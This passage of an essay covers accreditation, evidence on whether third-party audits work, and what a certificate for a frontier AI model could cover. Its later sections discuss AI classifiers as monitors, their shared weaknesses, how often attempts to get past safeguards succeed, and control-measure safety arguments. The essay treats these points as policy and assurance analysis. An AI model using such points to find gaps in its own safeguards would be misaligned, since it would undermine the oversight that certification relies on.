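### Accreditors that check one another

Accreditors evaluate one another, in a process called peer evaluation, rather than answering to a world authority. A team of experienced evaluators assesses an accreditor against ISO/IEC 17011, usually under one of six regional associations. In the Asia-Pacific association (APAC, 2026), a committee approves the evaluators, and a separate panel reviews the report on each accreditor. If the evaluators see room for improvement, they can record a "comment" even where the accreditor meets a requirement.

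An accreditor that passes can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. Emerson can then sell the same certified transmitter in many countries without paying a certifier in each one.

Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran a worldwide arrangement for certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran another for laboratories and inspection bodies. A single organisation registered in New Zealand replaced both on January 1, 2026, as Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) announced. The six regional associations continue to support peer evaluations.

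The change will take several years. By mid-April 2026 most former members of the two organisations had moved to the new one, and DAkkS followed in September. IAF and ILAC still formally exist, mainly to protect their marks, which certifiers and laboratories may keep using until at least January 1, 2029. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) asks regulators to update their laws and offers a model clause. The clause requires certificates to come from bodies accredited by a member of the new arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". Legislators could put this clause in a law on almost any product, but nobody could comply with it until at least one accreditor offered the relevant scope.

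Accreditors are recognized at different levels, and the higher levels are broad. In the structure IAF (2024) describes, an accreditor gains recognition for an activity such as product certification under ISO/IEC 17065, and IAF's members consider certificates at that level "equally reliable". Yet exida and TÜV Rheinland treat a product change in opposite ways. Equal reliability here means that both certifiers apply their schemes competently, not that the schemes are equally strict.

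Governments can also refuse to accept foreign certifiers' work. On August 5, 2026, China's certification regulator stopped US-based certifiers, with immediate effect, from making follow-up factory inspections under the China Compulsory Certification system, which covers 106 types of product. Xinhua's *China suspends CCC follow-up inspections by U.S.-based certification bodies* (2026) mentions no finding that the certifiers had become less competent.

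### One national accreditor or several

Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 allows each EU member state only one national accreditation body. Germany's is DAkkS, which is responsible for certifiers with their registered office in the country, according to its *Basics of accreditation Step 1 of the accreditation process*. Authorities elsewhere in the EU must recognise its accreditations as equivalent to their own. The regulation also forbids national accreditation bodies from competing with one another, so a German certifier such as TÜV Rheinland can't switch to a more lenient one in a neighbouring country. A certifier may apply abroad, however, if its own country's accreditation body doesn't cover the activity.

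The United States has several accreditors. A certifier can choose between ANAB and IAS, which both belong to the worldwide arrangement. Another accreditor, A2LA, expanded its services in July 2026 to cover certifiers and inspection bodies in a cyber security programme for industrial automation, according to the International Society of Automation's *A2LA Expands Accreditation Portfolio to Include ISASecure ACSSA Certification Body* (2026).

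A new field could benefit from the American arrangement, because one interested accreditor can begin without waiting for the others. However, certifiers may choose the accreditor they expect to be least demanding. Peer evaluation should limit this, since an accreditor that became too lax could lose its recognition. But because accreditors evaluate one another, they may hesitate to be harsh. The EU's rule removes the competition for customers, but it makes a whole country depend on one organisation's expertise.

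In both systems, the manufacturer pays the certifier and the certifier pays the accreditor, so both the certifier and the accreditor depend on fees from those they check. A single national accreditor is less exposed to this problem because its clients have few alternatives.

Neither system can make up for a weak standard. An accreditor assesses whether a certifier can apply a scheme properly. If the scheme overlooks an important hazard, a competent and impartial certifier may approve a dangerous product, and the accreditor may find nothing wrong with the certifier's work.

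### What an accreditor needs before it can start

DAkkS can accredit certifiers in a new field only once there is a stable standard whose requirements an auditor can check. Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about a requirement such as "The manufacturer shall keep risks low", but if the manufacturer must record every dangerous failure and analyse its cause, they can look for those records and analyses. Such requirements are difficult enough to write that ISO and IEC have a separate guide, ISO/IEC 17007, which ISO (2026) reissued in February.

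A standard alone doesn't specify how to assess a product, so the field also needs a certification scheme. An accreditor can judge whether a certifier is consistent only if the scheme's rules are written down.

Accreditation also requires criteria for the certifier's competence and assessors who can apply them. The assessors have to know the subject well enough to notice what the certifier's specialists missed, and they can't be working for the certifier or its clients. ISO/IEC 17011 includes a "resource review" early in the process (listed in the table of contents from DIN, the German standards institute), in which an accreditor has to establish whether it has suitable people for the assessment. Independent experts are hard to find in a small field, because most people with the necessary knowledge have worked for the companies concerned.

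Even a change to a familiar standard takes time. ISO is revising ISO/IEC 17065, which dates from 2012. DAkkS's *Upcoming publication of the revised accreditation standards* says the accreditor will take no applications for the new edition until ISO has published it and DAkkS has completed its own preparations, which include updating its forms and rules and training its assessors. DAkkS expected publication in the first half of 2026, but the German draft that DIN (2026) issued on August 28 still reproduced ISO's final draft. DIN lists mostly changes to terms, references and the handling of risk. In a new field, an accreditor would have to develop its forms, rules and assessor training from scratch.

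Finally, an accreditor needs certifiers to apply. It can't witness an audit until a certifier has a client, and a certifier may struggle to win its first client without accreditation. Functional safety had an easier start because many manufacturers make sensors, valves and controllers, and German inspection companies were already certifying such equipment before IEC 61508 appeared. A scheme for frontier models would have only a few developers as clients, so competing certifiers would have little business to share and an accreditor would have few audits to witness.

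## Does third-party certification make products and firms safer?

The accreditation chain depends on certifiers judging products fairly even though the manufacturers pay them. Researchers have tested a version of this assumption in pollution auditing, where someone can measure the same pollutants again a few days after an audit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm. The system's safeguards resemble those used in accreditation. The regulator recertifies each audit team every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that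 files inaccurate reports can lose its right to audit.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this system on 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. They estimated that an audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The researchers left about half the plants in the ordinary system and randomly assigned the rest to a new one for two years.

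| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Independent re-checks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Near the end of the trial, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to some plants in the ordinary system to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors did not know this could happen. The colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported almost 85%. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit. Auditors reported 37% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 10% for the colleges. For particulate matter, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true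 figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

Under the new system, the gap between reported and measured compliance fell from 29 percentage points to 5. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

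The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, gives the reduction as 28%. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose by only 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties may explain this. When it found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

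The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, if a central pool paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Some separate evidence supports the bonus, since reported pollution fell during the first year and then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The trial also lasted only two years, and the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year.

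Unlike auditors in the witnessed audits that accreditors use, Gujarat's auditors didn't know which readings would be re-checked. An auditor who falsified readings on ten visits, each with an independent 20% chance of a re-check, would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being re-checked at least once. The colleges also measured the pollution themselves. Watching the auditors work would probably have revealed less, since many of them evidently could do the job properly but had little reason to.

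The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant. The researchers put the benefits at $7,300, but they describe that estimate as tentative.

### Who chooses, who pays and who returns

Large clothing and electronics brands often hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits by one large auditing firm, at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. The study compared audits of the same supplier, so lasting differences between suppliers can't explain the results. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

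Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. All-female teams reported 6% more violations than all-male teams. Unannounced audits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

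Nobody went back to these factories to count the true number of violations, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so a longer list might come from a more careful auditor or just a fussier one. The 8% is small compared with the bias in Gujarat, but it is measured against audits that the brand paid for, which may also miss many violations. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan where a fire killed hundreds of workers in 2012, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified just weeks earlier that the factory met a respected labour standard.

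On average, auditors found 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. The repeat audits may have led factories to fix problems, as surveillance is meant to do. Factories may also have learned what auditors look for and hidden it, and the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

In these audits, a supplier that paid the auditor may also have had a say in choosing it. Pensamiento and Valdés, in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, separated payment from choice in an experiment with people playing firms and auditors. In one version, according to the online appendix, the firm had to click a button to pay while the auditor watched a screen that said payment was on its way. In another, the firm also chose the auditor. Auditors were more lenient when the firm had both chosen and paid them, especially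 if the evidence pointed to bad practices, but not when the firm had only paid them.

The chosen auditors were no more inclined to believe that the firm behaved well, so they seem to have been returning a favour. If the result holds outside the experiment, a regulator could let firms keep paying for audits as long as they couldn't pick the auditor. But people who briefly play auditors in an experiment have no staff to pay or major client to lose, so payment alone may matter more in a real market.

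Independence also does not guarantee a better audit. *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020) used data from a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. The brand's auditors were a second party in ISO/IEC's terms because their employer would use the results. This suggests that an auditor's independence from the factory may matter less than whether the auditor's employer wants accurate results.

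### Do certified firms have fewer accidents?

Accurate audits help a buyer only if certified firms or products are safer. Comparing accident rates at certified and uncertified firms isn't enough to show that certification makes firms safer, because firms that were already safe may be more likely to apply.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tried to separate these explanations in the case of OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard on which the newer ISO 45001 is based. They combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. The researchers then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certification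 reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

This is probably the best evidence in this section in favour of management-system certification, but the firms chose whether to apply. Suppose a company hires a strict new safety manager, who improves the machinery and applies for a certificate in the same year. Matching firms on past injuries wouldn't account for the new manager, so the estimated effect of certification would include the effect of the better machinery. Studies of OHSAS 18001 in other countries have been less encouraging, and some found little or no improvement.

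Results for COR, a Canadian safety certificate, are similar. The Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* reports that certified firms had 12% to 17% fewer injuries serious enough to require time off work, but no fewer minor ones. The largest drops were in forestry and construction, the most hazardous sectors. The researcher, Christopher McLeod, said the study's design could not show whether the programme had caused the lower rates.

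The causal evidence is stronger for government inspections, because California's workplace safety agency chose some high-hazard workplaces at random. The trade magazine ISHN reported that injury claims at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% over the following four years compared with similar uninspected ones, and compensation costs fell by 26%. The fall in claims is smaller than the 20% estimate for OHSAS 18001, but random selection rules out a new safety manager as the explanation. Workplaces also can't choose or replace these inspectors, as they can with certifiers.

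None of these studies isolates the effect of IEC 61508 certification. They examine workplace injuries or auditors' behaviour, whereas the pressure transmitter's certificate concerns whether the device will work on the rare occasions when a plant needs it. A researcher could study the effect directly by comparing dangerous failures in certified and uncertified transmitters. Suppose certification cut the rate of undetected dangerous failures from 80 to 40 per billion hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need to follow roughly 65,000 transmitters of each kind for a year and learn of every failure.

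Even then, the comparison could mislead, because plants that insist on certified equipment probably test it more carefully. They would find more of the hidden faults, which could make certified transmitters look worse. The argument for the certificate therefore relies mostly on the methods behind it. Fault analysis, code reviews and tests do find mistakes, and a manufacturer that expects an outside assessor has more reason to carry them out. That argument is reasonable, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how many accidents a certificate prevents.

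### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of medical-grade gel. To sell implants in the EU, it needed a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess medical devices. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, which certified its quality system.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later sued TÜV Rheinland. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* summarises the argument that the certifier could have detected the misconduct if it had properly reviewed PIP's business records, tested products and visited without warning. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the medical devices directive required a notified body to take such steps only when it had evidence that a device might not meet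 the requirements.

The court also confirmed that the notified body's role is meant to protect the people who receive the devices. But it left national courts to decide whether a patient could claim damages from the certifier, as the barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. National courts had already disagreed. In 2013, a French commercial court held TÜV Rheinland liable, whether or not PIP had deceived it. The German courts that had heard PIP cases before Schmitt's reached the Federal Court had all found TÜV Rheinland not liable.

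The manufacturer committed the fraud, but the scheme made it easy to hide. A certifier that reviews a quality system sees what the manufacturer has chosen to record. If it never tests an implant, it is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate further. Any surveillance audit that relies on documents has this weakness. In 2022, exida audited the pressure transmitter remotely. Nothing suggests that Emerson's records were false, but such an audit would have had difficulty exposing a manufacturer that secretly used a cheaper component.

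Accreditation probably wouldn't have caught PIP, because the rules didn't require the checks most likely to reveal the fraud. In a witnessed audit, the accreditor's assessor would have looked at the same false records as the auditor. Chemical analysis of a few implants taken from hospitals would have been a much better test.

EU rules now require something closer to this. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the court's ruling left it unclear whether notified bodies needed to make unannounced audits. Two months after the ruling, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, normally with tests on a sample of devices. Manufacturers can no longer prepare for every visit, though a fraud could still continue for years between unannounced audits.

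### The Brumadinho dam

In January 2019, a mining waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed about 270 people. Reuters' *Germany's TÜV Süd "shirking responsibility" over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears* (2021) describes claims in a German court that TÜV SÜD was responsible for certifying the dam four months earlier. According to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), by the legal campaign group ECCHR, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable despite documented signs of structural problems.

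Engineers judge a dam's stability by comparing its strength with the forces acting on it, and require a certain margin. The main allegation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, is that TÜV SÜD's employees noticed that this dam lacked the required margin, and then used new, faulty calculation methods to declare it safe. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. In Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by 'Significant Damages' Claim in Germany* (2021), the company said it believed that its Brazilian division and Vale had complied with the local laws and standards of the time.

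Courts are still examining the case. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that a criminal trial of employees of both companies opened in Brazil in February 2026, and that in April a higher court allowed the prosecution of Vale's former chief executive to resume. About 1,400 claimants are seeking around €600 million from TÜV SÜD in Munich, according to their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, in *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026). After hearings in May, the court planned to hear technical experts and witnesses, the firm said in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). Munich prosecutors expect to finish their own investigation by early 2027.

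If the allegation is true, the certifier itself failed at Brumadinho, because its auditors already had the crucial result and replaced an unwelcome calculation with a more convenient one. More inspections by the same people would not have helped, and someone would have had to stop them from making that substitution. The PIP auditors, by contrast, lacked information that an unannounced visit or a product test might have given them.

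An accreditor could have done this only if it had picked this file from among many in the four months before the collapse, and had an engineer on its team who understood the calculations. It would have been safer to fix the method and the minimum margin in advance, and to require certifiers to send every failed result to the regulator. The certifier and the mining company then couldn't have settled the matter between themselves.

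### Delve and software compliance reports

Software companies often need to show large customers that they protect data properly. Many do this with a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm reviews a company's security controls, or with certification to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, offered to speed up the process by using AI agents to collect evidence and write reports. In January 2026 its co-founder told Inc. magazine that it had over 1,000 customers.

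In March, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the compliance company Delve produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without real checks. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve told customers they were fully compliant when it had skipped major requirements. The allegations draw on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. Captain Compliance, which also sells compliance services, writes in *The Delve Scandal* that an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions written in advance.

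The low prices resemble those in Gujarat. Captain Compliance says customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of several certificates and reports, far less than traditional auditors charge. A low price doesn't prove fraud, because automation can save work, but a buyer has reason to ask who did the work when an audit is priced below the cost of the work it requires.

SOC 2 reports come from accounting firms and are outside the accreditation chain, so an accreditor would have had no part in checking them. ISO 27001 certifiers can be accredited, and an accreditor that asked for all of a certifier's reports, instead of a few files, could routinely check whether their conclusions are stock text. A customer with one report can't easily tell, but someone with several hundred from the same auditor can compare them in an afternoon.

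Customers that relied on the reports may also face liability and regulatory exposure if the certifications are flawed, according to *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an article from the security research firm IANS.

### When certification has worked

The evidence for third-party certification is strongest where clients had little control over their auditors. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state. Software now assigns an auditor to each plant, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditor can choose the match, and the plant pays a fixed fee. Auditors of AI developers could be assigned and paid the same way.

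Third-party monitors also tend to be more lenient when they can sell the audited firm other services or when they face more competition from other monitors, according to a review of many studies summarised in Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*. Competition among certifiers may lower prices and speed up the work, but this finding gives reason to doubt that it will raise standards, since the firm that wants to pass usually chooses the certifier.

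Certification also needs requirements that a second person can check. Gujarat's re-checks worked because two competent people who sample the same chimney within a few days should get similar readings. A judgement about whether a software team worked carefully enough is harder to repeat. A scheme can still have a second team examine the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion, but that costs more than another chimney reading, and a disagreement between the teams doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

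Finally, the firm has to face a penalty for a bad result. In Gujarat the regulator imposed it. In functional safety it often comes from buyers, who can refuse a transmitter that lacks a convincing certificate. IEC 61508 certification otherwise meets few of these conditions, since the manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier, certifiers compete for its business, and the standard doesn't require anyone to repeat a random sample of the certifiers' assessments. It depends heavily on buyers knowing enough to recognise a weak certificate, and on manufacturers losing those buyers if their products fail.

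## What could a certificate for a frontier model certify?

A certifier has to name what it assessed and the requirement that was met. Gujarat's auditors could check a particular chimney's gases against a legal limit. For a frontier model, a certifier could assess the weights, the deployed system with its safeguards, one application of the model, or the developer's process for managing risk. No established standard provides a suitable requirement for any of these.

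### Four things to certify

| What the certifier assesses | What a user could learn | What the user still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | What the model could and couldn't do in certain tests | How a product built on the model behaves |
| The deployed system | How one version did in those tests, with its safeguards and tools | Whether it is safe for the user's own purpose |
| One application | Whether the model is safe enough for one job in one setting | Whether other uses of the same model are safe |
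| The developer's process | Whether the developer tests its models and acts on the results | Whether any particular model is safe |

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, by three safety researchers at the University of York (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), describes two traditions that help in comparing these options. "Upstream" safety is AI developers' work on a model's general capabilities, such as testing whether it could help someone make a bomb. "Downstream" safety is the older engineering practice of assessing a system in the place where people will use it. The paper's example is a humanoid robot, for which an assessor could not tell which protection was needed by looking at the robot alone. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers need to limit its force. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection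 may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

A certificate for the weights would be purely upstream. The weights are easy to identify because they are a fixed file, but a single certificate would cover both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share weights but have different safeguards. The most natural requirement would be that the model lacks some dangerous capability, which would be valuable for models with downloadable weights because users can remove their safeguards. However, the most capable models would fail. For example, nobody could certify that GPT-6 Astra's weights lack dangerous cyber capabilities, given the security flaws it can find. Certificates for weights would therefore go mainly to the models that need oversight least.

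An application certificate would be most informative to the people who use that application. Suppose a shipping company adapts a frontier model to plan voyages, one of the uses that McDermid and colleagues mention. A certifier could list the hazards, such as a route through water that is too shallow, work out how the model might cause each one, and set an acceptable rate for each. But the certificate would do nothing about a person who asks the same model for help with a cyberattack in an ordinary chat window. A maritime regulator has neither the legal power nor the capacity to deal with risks outside shipping. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators handle risks that cut across sectors and advise each sector's regulators on the models.

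A certificate for the developer's process would resemble the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates firms can already get and would have the weakness that the PIP case exposed.

The deployed system is probably the best thing to certify when overseeing a release. Customers use the whole system, and its safety depends on safeguards that the weights alone don't include. The certifier would still have to decide where the system ends. If a business connects the model to its own email and payment software, the developer's certificate can't cover that software. The transmitter's safety manual states the conditions under which its figures hold, and a model's certificate could do the same.

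These certificates could also build on one another. McDermid and colleagues sketch a safety argument in three modules: one for the general-purpose model, one for a model adapted to a purpose, and one for the whole system around it. The shipping company's certifier could then reuse the developer's evidence. But the developer's findings are very general. Developers know that models can do worse when conditions differ from their training, but a car maker needs to know whether a system trained on French roads will misread a German sign. An engineer still has to compare the two countries' signs, including their sizes and meanings. McDermid and colleagues regard connecting general findings to specific uses in a systematic way as an open research problem.

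### Why a SIL does not transfer

The SIL, functional safety's pass-or-fail grade, applies to a safety function, not to a frontier model as a whole. IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one that keeps equipment safe "in respect of a specific hazardous event". In the chemical plant, that event was the vessel bursting, and the engineers would have needed a different target for a different vessel.

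A general-purpose model has no single hazardous event. Suppose a model gives a seriously wrong answer once in 1,000 requests. That rate hardly matters to someone choosing a film, but a company that asks for a daily plan for each of 100 ships would receive about 36 seriously wrong plans a year. No single target failure rate would suit both users.

Much simpler products already cause this difficulty. The car industry's safety standard lets engineers analyse a part without knowing where it will go, as a "safety element out of context". One of the York researchers advised on one such part, an electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one per front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors only at the rear. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing an actual car. A motor fits into a car in only a few ways, whereas users keep finding new uses for a frontier model.

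IEC 61508 also defines harm more narrowly than AI developers do, as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Some developers also test whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs, and a SIL would not measure that risk.

A model's failures are also mostly systematic. The computers that run it can fail at random, but the worse problem is that every copy has the same weaknesses. If a prompt gets dangerous instructions out of a model, it will probably work for anyone who finds it. Many of the development methods that IEC 61508 prescribes against systematic failures don't fit machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an unchanged reissue of the ISO and IEC technical report TR 5469, explains why. Training data largely replaces the written specification, so engineers don't have individual requirements like those Emerson's engineers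 traced. They also can't test each safety measure separately, because training examples added to reduce one risk may weaken the protection against another.

For reasons like these, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, concludes that engineers can hardly apply the SIL approach to machine learning.

A certifier could instead test the model without examining its internals, by sending it many requests and counting the failures. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that this is possible in theory but that statistical evaluation of safety-related software remains controversial. According to TR 5469, testers can put a statistical bound on a model's error rate, but only if their test inputs are sufficiently similar to those the model will receive in use. This condition is hard to meet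 for a frontier model because some users deliberately search for requests that the testers missed.

The failure rates are also far apart, although comparing them directly is unfair to AI developers, who count failures under deliberate attack while downstream engineers count failures in normal operation. The engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while McDermid and colleagues found developers reporting that attempts to get past safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time. Safeguards have improved since then, as Fable 5's newer classifier shows, but even a 1% success rate would be 10,000 times the engineers' target. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on what a failure leads to, which McDermid and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly leave out.

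### How functional safety standards treat AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 and above. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, explain that this is because AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, free from design faults, understandable, predictable and testable. They conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. At SIL 1, AI is "neither recommended nor not recommended", according to *AI at work* (2021).

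This advice covers only AI used to correct faults in a control system. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces the accompanying description, which is about systems whose rules engineers can derive from the specification and check against it. A language model doesn't work like that, so the committee presumably wasn't thinking of one. Still, the committee's concerns about predictability and testing apply at least as strongly to a frontier model.

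TR 5469 gives a fuller answer. It first asks what job the AI does, and sorts the possible jobs into usage levels.

| Usage level | The AI's job |
|---|---|
| A | It works inside the safety system |
| B | Engineers use it only to develop the safety system |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act |
| D | It is outside the safety function, and engineers have separated the two so that it can't affect it |

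The report then sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can show that it is sound. They can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the extra methods it needs. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out in 2024. One product can contain several classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

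A frontier model would probably belong to Class III in most safety roles, since its behaviour is so broad and hard to trace to its training. TR 5469 then offers a route only at level D, with the model separated from whatever keeps people safe. This makes sense in a chemical plant, where the main danger is the vessel and the model is optional, but it doesn't solve the problem of a frontier release, where the model itself may be the source of danger.

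Nobody can certify a product against TR 5469, because it contains guidance and no requirements. Ladkin also argues that its description of a model, as a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults, doesn't fit every AI system. In an experimental NASA fighter jet, for example, a neural network helped to steer the aircraft, so it was part of the controller. Ladkin's paper excludes large language models, but the objection seems relevant to them, because a model that runs code or makes payments is more like a controller than a store of knowledge.

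ISO and IEC are writing a successor, TS 22440, that will contain actual requirements. Its first part will cover AI inside safety functions, AI as a tool for developing them, and conventional safety functions that make an AI system safe, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The series was still in development in the spring of 2026. The comment period for a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on April 11, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS).

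The next edition of IEC 61508 will rely on this work. A draft of its scope on BSI's website applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software when combined with the extra requirements of TS 22440. The final text of the software part reached the formal approval stage on June 1, 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3* from DPS, Albania's standards body. Once both documents are published, certifiers should be able to assess many machine learning systems against them. For Class III systems, they will still need methods that TR 5469 could not supply.

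### A conventional safety function around the model

Engineers usually handle untrustworthy AI by putting a simpler safeguard around it. For example, an AI system may steer a factory robot while a light barrier cuts the robot's power if anyone steps too close. The certifier can then assess the barrier and largely ignore the AI. *AI at work* reports that a 2020 ISO/IEC document on trustworthy AI recommended this approach for safety-critical functions.

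TR 5469 describes several ways to guard against unsafe actions by an AI. A monitor can detect that the AI is about to do something unsafe and hand control to a simpler back-up, or switch the machine off. A supervisor can restrict the AI to a range of actions that engineers have already found safe. If the range is too narrow, though, the AI does little more than follow the limits, so there is no point in using it.

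Frontier developers' safeguards look similar at first. The less capable model that took over some of Fable 5's requests corresponds to the simpler back-up, so a certifier might hope to assess the classifiers thoroughly without assessing the underlying model.

However, the classifiers are AI systems too. A light barrier only has to detect an interrupted beam, but a classifier has to judge what a text means and what someone could do with it. The certifier would again lack a specification and have doubtful test coverage, though for a narrower task. TR 5469 allows an AI monitor if engineers consider whether it is independent enough of the system it monitors. McDermid and colleagues warn that using AI to monitor AI is prone to common mode failure, in which two systems fail in the same way at the same time. Two models with the same training data are likely to share limitations.

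Suppose a release has three safeguards, each of which misses 1% of attacks. If the misses are independent, one attack in a million (0.01³) gets past all three, which would meet the downstream engineers' target. But if a tenth of the attacks that beat the first safeguard also beat the other two, one attack in a thousand gets through. A certifier would therefore have to test the safeguards together, with attackers who look for a shared weakness.

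Blocking a request isn't always safe either. Refusing to answer a question about explosives changes nothing, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a hospital's patient records could leave them worse than before. TR 5469 makes a similar point about moving machinery, where a monitor has to act while the system can still reach a safe state.

Some safeguards are more conventional. Developers can run a model's code in a sandbox (an isolated part of a computer), require a person's approval before a payment, or check who a customer is before giving access to a restricted version. Assessors know how to examine such controls, and TR 5469 mentions a sandbox as a way to achieve the separation of level D. These controls can limit what a model does through its tools, but they can't stop dangerous information in an answer from reaching the user, because the answer itself has to get through.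 Developers still depend on the model's training and the classifiers for that, so a conventional safety function can cover only part of a frontier release.

### Safety cases and developers' own frameworks

A certifier could assess a safety case instead of requiring a SIL or a list of prescribed methods. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined setting. Companies in several industries already give them to regulators. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* proposes them in place of SILs for AI. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the IET, a British engineering institution, also expects "alternative safety arguments" to fill the gap between AI and the existing standards. ISO/PAS 8800, an ISO document on AI safety in road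 vehicles, describes the evidence needed to support such an argument, according to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles*.

A developer would state what it claims about a release and why, and the certifier would decide whether the evidence supports the claim. This approach is the best answer to the objection that frontier models have no standard to meet. The developer could update its argument as models change, without waiting years for a new edition of a standard.

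McDermid and colleagues discuss four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues proposed for advanced AI in 2024:

- The model is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome.
- Control measures would prevent the outcome.
- The model could cause the outcome but reliably behaves as intended.
- A credible AI adviser judges that the model poses no catastrophic risk.

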